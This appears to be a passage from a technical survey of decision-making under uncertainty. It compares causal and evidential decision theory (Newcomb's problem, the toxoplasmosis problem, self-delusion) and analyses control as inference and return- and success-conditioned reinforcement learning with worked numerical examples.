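An approximate version of the method has to compare policies using a limited number of simulated runs, so a bad policy may look good by chance. Tolpin's algorithm therefore ensures that if two policies in a comparison take the same action in the same state on the same visit, the same thing happens to both. Tolpin tested this on a small grid where the agent starts beside a swamp and slips half the time. With these shared random outcomes, the agent mostly took the safe detour, but when outcomes were drawn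 separately for each policy, it often took the short route past the swamp.

Sampling a whole policy differs from randomizing each action. Suppose one action ends an episode with a reward of 1, while another gives no reward and half the time returns the agent to the same choice. Tolpin's method picks the first action with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 percent. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, a common approach that adds a bonus for unpredictable behavior, picks it only about 55 percent of the time, because the second action may let the agent collect the bonus again.

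The method's results depend on the scale of the rewards. In ordinary planning, multiplying every reward by ten does not change the choice of policy, but here it concentrates the probability on the best policy. An agent that samples from the table's first set of probabilities earns about 0.2 per visit, and with the second set it earns 0.48 in the original units. Tolpin defends this by treating the size of a reward as the strength of a preference. In blackjack, where the best possible policy loses 0.06 per hand, the method lost 0.19 with the original rewards and 0.12 with rewards 100 times larger. But in one version of a driving puzzle with flat tires, dividing the rewards by five raised the success rate from 47 to 57 percent, because the approximate inference worked badly when the probabilities were too concentrated.

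Tolpin assumes the planner has a simulator that responds correctly to any policy. If the simulator were an observational model of the forest, the method would assign high probability to hugging every bear, because J would be wrong.

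## The view that an agent's own actions are evidence

In Tolpin's method, an agent never draws conclusions about hidden facts from its own choices. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should. According to causal decision theory, it should judge an action only by the action's effects. Evidential decision theory holds that the agent should judge an action by how good an outcome it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, including what the action indicates about things it cannot affect.

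### Two ways to calculate expected utility

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe the disagreement with a causal graph of three variables. A hidden state s influences both the action a and the outcome e, and the action also influences the outcome:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

Both theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility, which is the decision theorist's term for expected reward. An evidential decision theorist calculates it with the ordinary conditional,

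P(e | a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · P(e | s, a),

and a causal decision theorist with the interventional one,

P(e | do(a)) = Σₛ P(s) · P(e | s, a).

The only difference is whether the action changes the agent's belief about the hidden state.

These are the same formulas as in the forest example, where the bear was the hidden state. But P(a | s) now describes the agent making the current decision, which believes that the hidden state influences its choice, rather than an earlier policy that the planner was about to replace. So the objection that the records are out of date no longer applies.

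### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast this choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

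Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, and the agent initially thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

| Calculation | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. The causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because doing so has a causal value $1,000 higher regardless of how likely the agent thinks the opaque box is to be full.

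The best argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up much richer. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) also explains why the evidential calculation can seem natural. To work out how much you would get from an action, you consider only the possibilities in which you take it, and in those the probability of the hidden state is P(s | a).

The best argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either already in the box or not. In either case the second box adds $1,000, so a friend who could see inside would always tell you to take both. On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor gave them a better choice to begin with. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31 percent of philosophers favored taking both boxes and 21 percent taking one.

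A causal agent will pay to change its own later choice. In a variation of Newcomb's problem by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The fine makes taking one box the better choice, so the predictor fills the opaque box and the agent ends up with $700,000. Without the contract, it would expect $501,000. Evidential agents refuse the contract because they expect to take one box anyway.

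### The toxoplasmosis problem

The toxoplasmosis problem favors using p(reward | do(actions)). A parasite makes people ill and also makes them more likely to pet cats. An agent who may have the parasite can pet a kitten. Petting it gives a reward of 1, having the parasite gives a reward of −10, and petting has no effect on infection.

In Everitt and colleagues' version, half of all people are infected, and 80 percent of infected people pet the kitten, compared with 20 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 400 infected and 100 healthy people pet it. The average utility is −7 for those who pet it and −2 for those who don't. An evidential agent that uses these figures doesn't pet the kitten. A causal agent keeps the probability of infection at one half and calculates an expected utility of −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so it pets the kitten.

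The argument for petting the kitten is that it makes the agent better off by 1, whether the agent is infected or healthy. An evidentialist can answer that if infected people are more likely to pet kittens, petting one is evidence of infection, and a rational agent shouldn't ignore evidence. But leaving the kitten alone only spares the agent bad news. The philosopher David Lewis accused evidential decision theory of recommending this kind of news management in general.

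Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers get the most utility. By this standard, it is right to take one box and to pet the kitten, so each theory fails one of the two problems. A two-boxer would reject the standard for Newcomb's problem because it compares people whose boxes were filled differently.

### Evidence from the next action or the whole policy

An agent that makes a series of decisions has more of its own behavior to use as evidence. Everitt and colleagues find two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to this setting. The agent can condition on its next action alone or on its entire future policy.

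Let h be the history so far, aₜ the next action, eₜ the observation that follows and u(eₜ) its utility. The agent's model, μ, includes beliefs about its own future actions. The value of following a policy π is then one of the following:

- **Action-evidential:** V(h aₜ) = Σ μ(eₜ | h, aₜ) · [u(eₜ) + V(h aₜ eₜ)]
- **Policy-evidential:** V(h aₜ) = Σ μ(eₜ | h, aₜ, π from t + 1 on) · [u(eₜ) + V(h aₜ eₜ)]
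- **Causal:** V(h aₜ) = Σ μ(eₜ | h, do(aₜ)) · [u(eₜ) + V(h aₜ eₜ)]

Each sum runs over the possible next observations, later actions follow π, and the value after the agent's last step is zero. The policy must also be time-consistent, meaning the agent will still want to follow it at later steps.

Causal decision theory has only one extension, because intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for eₜ as intervening on aₜ alone. To see why, delete the factors for all the future actions. The probability of the future observations, up to the last step m, is then

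Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(eₜ | s, h, aₜ) · μ(eₜ₊₁ | s, …) ⋯ μ(eₘ | s, …).

When we intervene on the actions, we predict eₜ by summing over all later observations, starting with the last. Each later factor sums to one, which leaves Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(eₜ | s, h, aₜ) = μ(eₜ | h, do(aₜ)). When we condition on the actions instead, each later action adds a factor, such as μ(aₜ₊₁ | s, …), that depends on the hidden state and so stays in the sum. This is why a second hug of the same bear raised the predicted reward for the first one.

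The two evidential theories lead to different choices in a longer version of the toxoplasmosis problem. The agent can first see a doctor, who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. An agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but only 20 percent of the time if it is infected. The other numbers are as before.

| Theory | Value of skipping the doctor | Value of seeing the doctor | Choice |
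|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | −4.29 | −4 | Doctor |
| Policy-evidential | −3.55 | −4 | No doctor |
| Causal | −4.40 | −4 | Doctor |

Both evidential agents would refuse to pet a kitten if they met one. The action-evidential agent treats this refusal as evidence that it is healthy only once it meets the kitten. At the start, it considers only the decision to skip the doctor, which infected and healthy agents are equally likely to make.

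The policy-evidential agent reasons from the start that it is the kind of agent that would refuse the doctor. This lowers its estimated chance of infection from 50 to about 35 percent, so the doctor no longer seems worth the fee. If its plan actually has no connection with the parasite, such agents will have a 50 percent infection rate and an average utility of −5.

The causal agent's choice depends on which uncertainties the designer puts into the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show how to merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any sequence of actions and observations. The evidential agents then behave as before, but the causal agent makes the same choices as the action-evidential one. Identical observable probabilities can therefore support different causal conclusions, as in the example of the injured hockey player. Everitt and colleagues leave open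 how a designer should decide what belongs in the hidden state.

### Self-delusion

The main objection to conditioning on one's own actions is that it can lead an agent to false beliefs. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) gives the example of a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses it to generate artificial data. The statistician would never treat the artificial data as new observations for updating the model, because they only reflect what the model already contained.

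Ortega and colleagues call the corresponding error in agents self-delusion. In their example with the prize and the frog, suppose a program has learned a model of the expert, who always opens the right box. Without knowing where the prize is, it picks box 1 at random and treats this choice as if the expert had made it. Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

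The program now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2. An intervention instead deletes the factor for the expert's choice, so the probability stays at one half.

Here, looking inside the box corrects the error at once. With noisier feedback it can last, as in the demonstration with five slot machines. (The best machine pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent, and the expert plays the best one 60 percent of the time.) The sample runs went as follows:

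| Treatment of past actions | Run | Plays of the best machine in 20 rounds | Plays of the best machine in the last 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditioning | 2 | 17 | 5 |
| Conditioning | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Intervening | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Intervening | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Intervening | 3 | 12 | 4 |

Three runs per method show very little. Two of the six runs failed to settle on the best machine, both in the conditioning group. If the method made no difference, both failures would still be in that group one time in five.

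The runs also fit the stated probabilities poorly. A program that imitates this expert should never have more than a 60 percent chance of playing any one machine. Yet in the first conditioning run it plays machine 3 on 18 rounds in a row, which has a probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. The program that produced the runs may have chosen less randomly than the expert described.

The probabilities provide a stronger argument. Suppose machine 1 is best, but the program is almost sure that machine 3 is. In 100 rounds it will play machine 3 about 60 times and machine 1 about 10 times. If it counts its choices as evidence, each of the 50 extra plays of machine 3 multiplies the odds of machine 3 over machine 1 by six, for a total factor of about 6⁵⁰.

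The payouts count against machine 3, which will produce about 30 more losses than wins, while machine 1 will produce about five more wins than losses. Each surplus result divides the odds in favor of machine 3 by three, so together they divide the odds by about 3³⁵. The program's choices multiply the odds by 6⁵⁰, which is far larger, so it grows more confident in the wrong machine. If it treats its choices as interventions, only the payouts count and it gradually corrects the error.

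### Whose choice was it?

An evidentialist can accept this arithmetic and still defend evidential decision theory. The program conditioned on "the expert opened box 1", but its actual evidence was "I opened box 1 without knowing where the prize was". A model that distinguishes the two gives a probability of one half by ordinary conditioning, so the error is in the program's model of itself.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy fits this reply. They advise treating an action and its intervened version as two different symbols. In their training method, the program picks an action and the expert then shows what they would have done. The program learns to predict the expert's next choice from a history that contains its own earlier actions. It chose those actions without knowing the hidden fact, so they carry no extra information about it. The program therefore learns the interventional quantity by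 ordinary prediction.

A causal decision theorist can make the same mistake. Everitt and colleagues' causal agent intervenes only on its next action and counts its past actions as evidence. If it used the expert's probabilities as a model of itself, it could keep playing a bad slot machine. Whether past actions are evidence depends on what influenced them. If a parasite actually makes the agent more likely to pet kittens, then having petted one is evidence of infection and a reason to see a doctor.

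Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that evidential and causal decision theory no longer differ if both sides may justify their probabilities in any way they like. An evidentialist who makes this defense, using causal knowledge to decide which conditional probability is relevant, may in effect be doing causal decision theory.

### The tickle defense

Some evidentialists argue that an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires will find no further correlation between its choice and the hidden state. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this argument, known as the tickle defense, in the early 1980s. Eells assumed that the hidden state can influence a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.

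Suppose the parasite works entirely by producing a craving to pet cats, which 80 percent of infected and 20 percent of healthy people feel. An agent that notices the craving has an 80 percent chance of being infected whether or not it pets the kitten. Petting the kitten is then worth −7 and leaving it alone −8. For an agent without the craving, the values are −1 and −2. An evidential agent that knows whether it has the craving will therefore pet the kitten in either case, as a causal agent would.

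The craving plays the same role as the intended action in Rezende and colleagues' models, because the hidden state influences the action only through it. People must sometimes resist the craving, just as the agent must sometimes depart from its intended action, because otherwise the probability of infection given a craving and no petting is undefined. Everitt and colleagues give every action a positive probability in their models for this reason.

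Newcomb's problem is harder for the defense. Let g be the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box, minus the probability that it is full if the agent takes both. The evidential advantage of taking one box is $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, so the agent should take both only if g is less than 0.001.

*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) describes the philosopher Brian Skyrms's model of an agent thinking this through, in which g shrinks toward zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. An undecided agent has a large g and leans toward taking one box. As it becomes more confident that it will do so, g falls to 0.001, where the two options look equally good. If it became any more confident, taking both boxes would look better and it would lean back toward that option. Many agents therefore get stuck, almost sure that they will take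 one box, so evidential deliberation does not reliably lead to the causal answer.

Huttegger replies that an agent has no reason to stop thinking when two options look equally good, because it may have more to learn about itself. In Huttegger's model, g keeps shrinking after that point. Once g is below 0.001, taking both boxes looks better, and the agent eventually becomes certain that it will take both. The evidential agent may start out favoring one box, but it ends up agreeing with the causal agent.

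This works only if the agent believes that its beliefs, desires and decision rule fully explain its choice, which Huttegger calls acting with integrity. If the agent thinks the predictor knows something about its decision-making that the agent can't discover by reflection, g may never fall far enough. Lewis had raised a related objection, that decision theory should also guide people with imperfect self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that an agent moved by hidden factors is in an awkward position under either.

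### Interventions as conditional probabilities

Another argument is that P(e | a) and P(e | do(a)) may not be different kinds of quantity. Hausman (2010), in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities*, states the usual view that conditioning takes a probability distribution as given, while intervening changes it. Huber (2024), in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention are conditional probabilities, provided we condition on everything we have learned. Someone who observes an action learns that it happened, and someone who intervenes also learns that they made it happen.

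Huber works with causal models in which all randomness comes from exogenous variables, those whose causes lie outside the model. Write u for their values, x for the value we set and v for the values of the other variables. The probability after the intervention is then

Σᵤ P(v | x, u) · P(u).

Every prediction in this sum is conditional on x. Ordinary conditioning would weight the predictions by P(u | x), but learning that someone has set x gives no information about u, so the weights stay at P(u). In the forest, u includes the kind of bear, and the formula gives 0.25 for hugging. Huber concludes that at least one version of causal decision theory is a form of evidential decision theory in which the agent uses its total evidence. An earlier version of the argument, *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, describes causation as a correlation between what people do and what they observe.

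The formula can fail in practice because the exogenous variables u also determine what the agent would normally do. If u would lead the agent to run from a grizzly, it would hug the bear under the same u only if there were an intervention, so P(v | x, u) is undefined. Huber acknowledges the problem and notes that one can then consult the causal model. In these cases, one still needs causal assumptions even if the quantity is called a conditional probability.

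The statistician Philip Dawid keeps both quantities in one notation by adding a variable F, much like the extra parent that Pearl adds to the graph. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) uses the example of deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. X is 1 for aspirin and 0 for none, and Y is how long the headache lasts. F is "idle" if people chose for themselves, and 0 or 1 if someone imposed that treatment.

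If people take aspirin only for bad headaches, the distribution of Y given X = 1 differs depending on whether F is idle or 1. There is no confounding if Y is independent of F once we know X, so that it makes no difference whether someone chose the aspirin or had it imposed on them. Dawid gives F no probability distribution because it only indicates which situation we are asking about. Both predictions for the forest are then ordinary conditionals on hugging, 0.85 when F is idle and 0.25 when F is set to "hug".

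### Choices that someone else can predict

These replies resolve most of the disagreement about planning from another agent's records. Evidentialists and causalists can both reject 0.85 as the value of hugging in the dark, because the planner knows it is not the agent that saw the bears. They still disagree about cases where an agent's choice remains correlated with something the agent cannot affect, even after it has accounted for everything it knows about its own reasons.

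Newcomb's problem is such a case if the predictor is good enough. A true intervention would have to be independent of what is in the box, but a predictor that is right about 99 percent of deliberate choices will usually foresee the agent's choice too. So a causal decision theorist can't defend taking both boxes by saying that a free choice is an intervention and F is therefore no longer idle. The causalist has to argue that an agent should evaluate its choice as if it were an intervention, because only the effects of a choice are reasons for making it, and the evidentialist denies this.

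Pearl thinks structural causal models settle the debate because they show how to compute the effects of actions. But a method for computing effects doesn't settle whether an agent should care only about effects, which is a question about rationality.

Isaacs and Levinstein try to make progress with a case that needs no outside predictor. A prisoner, John, will go free if a coin has landed heads and be tortured if it has landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes green for heads or red for tails, with 90 percent reliability. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. John is certain that he would make the same choice each time.

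John sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, the chance of torture is 90 percent. If he is someone who pays, this might be the second round after a green light in the first, in which case the chance is only 50 percent. Paying therefore lowers his estimate of the risk, and under evidential decision theory he should pay if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But paying doesn't affect the coin, and no later decision depends on it, so it only gives him evidence that his risk is lower. Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the calculation depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know what time it is.

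They also point out that taking one box doesn't require evidential reasoning. Under functional decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer wherever anyone runs or simulates it. A predictor that simulates the agent would then make a different prediction, so the agent takes one box. John's procedure has no influence on the coin, so he keeps his dollar. When a program plays against a copy of itself, Everitt and colleagues see the same need for a connection that ordinary causal graphs leave out, because the copy will make the same choice although neither program causes the other's.

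## The view that a planner can condition on success

An evidential agent estimates the reward to expect given an action. A planner can also assume a good outcome and compute p(actions | success), the distribution of actions among trajectories that reached a desired outcome or return. Choosing actions from this distribution is called success conditioning.

Researchers have developed the idea in two forms. In control as inference, a designer adds a variable for success to a probabilistic model of the environment, then computes the distribution of actions given that the variable is true. In return-conditioned learning, a neural network is trained on records to predict each action from the state and the return that followed, and a user later gives it a high return as input. Both turn planning into a problem that standard inference or prediction tools can solve. But in a random environment, good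 outcomes are partly due to luck, so conditioning on them selects for luck as well as good actions.

### A gamble and a sure thing

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe option that gives a reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 0.5, so the agent should take the safe option. The records of past choices come from an agent that tossed a coin to decide.

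Nothing that affects the payout also affects the coin, so there is no confounding here. The expected reward of the gamble is 0.5 whether we observe the choice or set it by intervention, and a planner that used either quantity would choose correctly.

Among 1,000 recorded choices, about 500 are safe and pay 1, 50 are winning gambles and 450 are losing ones. Gambling is the only way to get 5, so a policy that conditions on a return of 5 always gambles. It earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.75 that the coin-tosser earned. The mistake is to judge the gamble only by its 50 wins, leaving out the 450 losses.

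Control as inference uses a softer definition of success. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each step an "optimality variable" that is true with probability exp(r), where r is the reward. (Probabilities can't exceed 1, so this requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward ensures this without changing the results below.) With equal prior probabilities for the two actions, each action's weight is the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes:

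safe: e¹ ≈ 2.72

gamble: 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 15.74

The probability of the gamble given success is therefore 15.74/(15.74 + 2.72), or about 0.85. An agent that samples its action from this distribution earns an average reward of 0.57, which is less than it would earn by choosing its action with a coin toss.

Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying them by ten makes the agent almost certain to gamble, while shrinking them toward zero makes it nearly indifferent. No scale brings the chance of gambling below about 49 percent.

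### How conditioning on success changes the odds

The error comes from the transition probabilities. Let O be the event that the current step and all later ones are successful, and let β(s′) be the probability that all later steps are successful from state s′. By Bayes' rule,

p(s′ | s, a, O) = p(s′ | s, a) · β(s′) / Σ p(s″ | s, a) · β(s″),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s″. The current reward depends only on s and a, so its factor cancels.

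This has the same form as the observational conditional in the forest example, except that the chance of later success replaces the chance that the behavior policy hugs the bear. In the gamble example, the probability of winning rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × e⁵/15.74, or about 0.94.

Levine shows what this does to values. Let V(s′) = log β(s′), and let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability of O after taking action a in state s. Then

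Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)).

An ordinary planner would use the average of V(s′) instead of the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The exponential gives most of the weight to the best outcome, even an unlikely one. For the gamble, the logarithmic formula gives log 15.74, or about 2.76, while the ordinary average is 0.5. The two calculations agree if the transition is deterministic, because there is only one next state.

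In Levine's interpretation, the calculation assumes that the agent can control the environment as well as its own actions, but is penalized for changing the real odds. Winning 94 percent of the time would bring the gambler 4.71 on average. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the altered odds and the real ones, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. Subtracting this penalty of 1.96 gives the value of 2.76. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in planners that condition on reaching a goal. These planners favor trajectories where chance events bring the goal about.

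### Keeping the real odds

Levine's remedy is to forbid the agent to change the odds. Instead of computing the exact distribution given success, we look for the closest distribution of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ),

where τ is a whole trajectory. The initial state and transition probabilities are the real ones, and only the policy π can vary. In causal terms, this is a policy intervention.

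"Closest" means having the smallest KL divergence, which is the average under q of the logarithm of the ratio between q and the target distribution. The target is proportional to the real transition probabilities times exp(total reward). The transition factors appear on both sides of the ratio and cancel, which leaves the problem of maximizing

E_q[Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) − log π(aₜ | sₜ)].

This is the objective of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning: the expected reward plus the policy's entropy (its randomness). The resulting values use the ordinary average of V(s′) over next states, so one lucky outcome no longer dominates.

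In the gamble example, the weights are now exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65 for the gamble and e ≈ 2.72 for the safe option. The chance of gambling falls to about 38 percent, and the agent earns 0.81 on average. Multiplying the rewards by ten now helps, reducing the chance of gambling to 0.7 percent. Tolpin shows that inference over whole policies gives the same probabilities in one-step problems like this one.

Keeping the real odds means the planner no longer conditions on success exactly, because a distribution with those odds usually can't match the one conditioned on success. Levine calls this "a bit unsatisfying", but shows that it is a case of structured variational inference, a standard method of approximating a distribution with one of a restricted form.

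The fix also leaves out uncertainty about the odds themselves. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) argues that control as inference fails to explore because it ignores what the agent doesn't know about its environment. The paper shows that on some problems the method's total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

### Planning as a separate kind of inference

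Levine's objective still gives the agent credit for acting randomly, which an ordinary planner has no reason to want. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues argue that planning is a distinct kind of inference. They write each kind as a search for the distribution q that maximizes the average log-probability and reward of a trajectory plus an entropy term. Only the entropy term differs:

| Kind of inference | Randomness that the entropy term counts | What it finds |
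|---|---|---|
| Marginal | States and actions | Distribution of actions given success |
| Maximum a posteriori (MAP) | None | Single best-scoring trajectory |
| Marginal MAP | States, given the whole action sequence | Best fixed action sequence |
| Planning | Each next state, given the current state and action | Best policy |

A planner must average over chance events but can choose its own actions. The planning entropy therefore includes the randomness of the transitions but not of the policy. MAP inference leaves out both, so it selects the trajectory in which the gamble wins, which scores 0.1 × e⁵ (about 14.8) against 2.72 for the safe option. In a deterministic environment, MAP, marginal MAP and planning inference all find the same optimum.

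Changing the entropy term doesn't remove the bias toward luck. With the rewards at their original scale, planning inference compares 15.74 for the gamble with 2.72 for the safe option, so it always gambles. It chooses the safe option only when the risk parameter, which scales the rewards, is below about 0.3. Shrinking the rewards didn't help marginal inference because it also weakened the agent's preferences until its choice was almost random, whereas a planner that gets no credit for randomness acts on even a slight preference.

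To show what goes wrong when a planner uses the wrong kind of inference, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built an environment where the agent can give up some reward to reduce its need to react to events. A planner based on marginal MAP evaluates fixed sequences of actions, so it made this trade and earned 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. Their own planner kept the need to react and earned 1. However, their planner is approximate, and exact MAP and marginal MAP did better on small test problems with little randomness.

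*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) later showed that adding a correction to standard variational inference gives the same planning objective. Existing inference software might therefore need only an extra term to plan correctly.

### Policies that take a target return

Decision Transformer, a program from 2021, made return-conditioned learning popular. It learns to predict the next recorded action from recent history, which includes the state, the action and the return still to come at each step. To use it, someone enters a desired return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this method to conditional behavior cloning, since the program copies what the recorded agent did on trajectories with a given return and never learns a value function.

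An agent that picks its own target and then conditions on it as if it had already happened makes a mistake similar to the self-delusion described in the last section. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, prove exactly when this causes trouble. With unlimited data, a policy conditioned on a target reliably achieves it if and only if

p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, target) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁).

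Learning that a trajectory reached the target must not change the probability of any state, given the earlier states and actions. A target of 5 in the gamble example fails this test because it raises the probability of winning from 0.1 to 1. A target of 1 passes, and the agent gets 1, which is more than it gets on average with a target of 5.

Lowering the target doesn't always work, though. In one of Paster and colleagues' examples, one option always pays 1, while the other is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall. The recorded agent chose both equally often, so a third of the trajectories that returned 1 came from the gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore picks the gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

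Paster and colleagues also tested Decision Transformer on a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a player gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The data were 5 million steps of play by a random agent and an expert program. With the best target, Decision Transformer scored 0.57, compared with 0.70 for a standard method that learns values. Using all the data instead of 5 percent didn't improve Decision Transformer's results.

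Their own method, ESPER, scored 0.81. It sorts trajectories into clusters, using a label that must not help a second network predict what the environment does next. It then conditions on the cluster's average return rather than each trajectory's return. In the gamble example, the clusters would be "safe", with an average of 1, and "gamble", with an average of 0.5, so conditioning on the highest average would produce the right choice.

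*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler test with two slot machines. The better machine pays 1 with probability 1 − p and the worse one with probability p, where p is at most one half. The recorded agent played the better machine only a fraction p of the time, so each machine's payouts make up p(1 − p) of the records. A policy that conditions on a payout therefore plays each machine half the time and averages 0.5, whatever p is. For p = 0.1, always playing the better machine would average 0.9.

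The policies that Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples behaved as this calculation predicts, and their own method came close to the best possible score for every p they tried. That method gives each trajectory a code that may carry information about the agent's actions, but none about rewards or transitions beyond what the history and the current action already reveal. It then uses a value function to pick the code with the highest expected return. Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER can confuse two very different behaviors that have the same average return. Their method avoids this, but they concede that it still has trouble combining the good parts of different mediocre trajectories.

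### Conditioning on an action's advantage

More recent robot-learning systems often condition the policy on the advantage instead of the return. The advantage is how much better an action is expected to do than the policy's average in that state. *π∗0.6* (2025) gives a robot-control model a yes-or-no label for whether an action's estimated advantage is above a threshold. *ROVE* (2026) uses a similar label for humanoid robots and counts short action sequences as good if their estimated advantage is in the top 30 percent.

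An accurate advantage averages over luck before anyone labels the data. In the gamble example, the safe option has an advantage of 0.25 over the coin-tosser and the gamble has one of −0.25, even when it wins. But the system has to learn a value function, which return-conditioned learning was meant to avoid.

The policy may also fail to use the label. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) found that policies had largely learned to ignore the advantage, since training updates based on real and random advantages were nearly identical in direction.

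### What success conditioning optimizes

Conditioning on a payout raised the win rate but did not find the best slot machine. With p = 0.1, the recorded agent won 18 percent of the time, and the conditioned policy wins 50 percent. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, argues that the method should be seen as a cautious way to improve on the behavior policy, not a way to find the best policy in one step.

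Suppose each trajectory either succeeds or fails. Let Q(s, a) now be the probability of success if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the behavior policy π, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the actions π takes. By Bayes' rule, the success-conditioned policy is

π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

Each action gains or loses probability in proportion to its chance of success. If the agent uses π₊ for one step and then returns to π, its chance of success rises by a fraction

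Var(Q) / V(s)²,

where the variance is over the actions of π in state s. Russo calls this quantity the action-influence. It can't be negative, and Russo proves that using π₊ at every step improves the chance of success by at least this fraction. In the slot-machine example, it is 1.78, which matches the rise from 0.18 to 0.50.

The agent can then collect new data with the improved policy and condition on success again. Each round multiplies the odds of playing the better machine by nine, so the success rate rises from 0.18 to 0.50, then 0.82, then 0.89. Russo warns that progress may stall in other problems, because nothing forces the agent to keep trying actions it has dropped.

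Russo also identifies the optimization problem that π₊ solves. It maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement, which scores the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy visited. The constraint is a limit on how far the policy may move, measured by the chi-squared divergence

χ²(π₊ ‖ π) = Σₐ π(a | s) · (π₊(a | s)/π(a | s) − 1)².

This limit equals the action-influence, so it is determined by the records. Both sides of the constraint are averages over the states that successful trajectories visit. The divergence is especially large when a policy moves probability to actions that were rare in the records, so π₊ stays close to behavior that was common in them.

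Because the action-influence exactly determines how much the policy changes, a designer can estimate the improvement by comparing the old and new policies, without testing the new one. A small change in the policy means a small improvement. In Russo's example, two slot machines pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If the original policy plays both equally often, conditioning on success raises the payout rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is only 1 percent of the possible gain.

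### When success and expected reward come apart

Russo's guarantee applies to the chance of success, so it is consistent with the gamble example. Conditioning on a return of 5 raised the probability of getting 5 from 0.05 to 0.1, although it reduced the average reward from 0.75 to 0.5. "Getting 5" was a poor definition of success for an agent that wants a high average.

Russo gives a definition that always matches expected reward. Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then label each trajectory a success by lot, with probability equal to its rescaled return. A higher chance of success then always means a higher expected return. Here is how this and other definitions change the coin-tosser's behavior in the gamble example:

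| Definition of success | Chance of success, safe option | Chance of success, gamble | Chance of gambling after conditioning | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By lot, with probability return/5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Return of at least 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 9% | 0.95 |
| By lot, with probability exp(return − 5) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 85% | 0.57 |
| Return of 5 | 0 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.50 |

(The third row is exact control as inference, after subtracting the highest reward.)

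The faithful definition in the first row improves on the coin-tosser's 0.75, but a threshold of 1 does better because it separates the two actions more sharply. Russo proves that the one-step gain from any definition, relative to the gain from the faithful one, is the product of two numbers. The first is how much more the chance of success varies between actions, relative to its average, than it does under the faithful definition. The second is the correlation between an action's advantage under the chosen definition and its true advantage. The product is 2.45 × 1 for a threshold of 1 and 3 × (−1) for a return of 5, which has a larger effect but favors the worse action.

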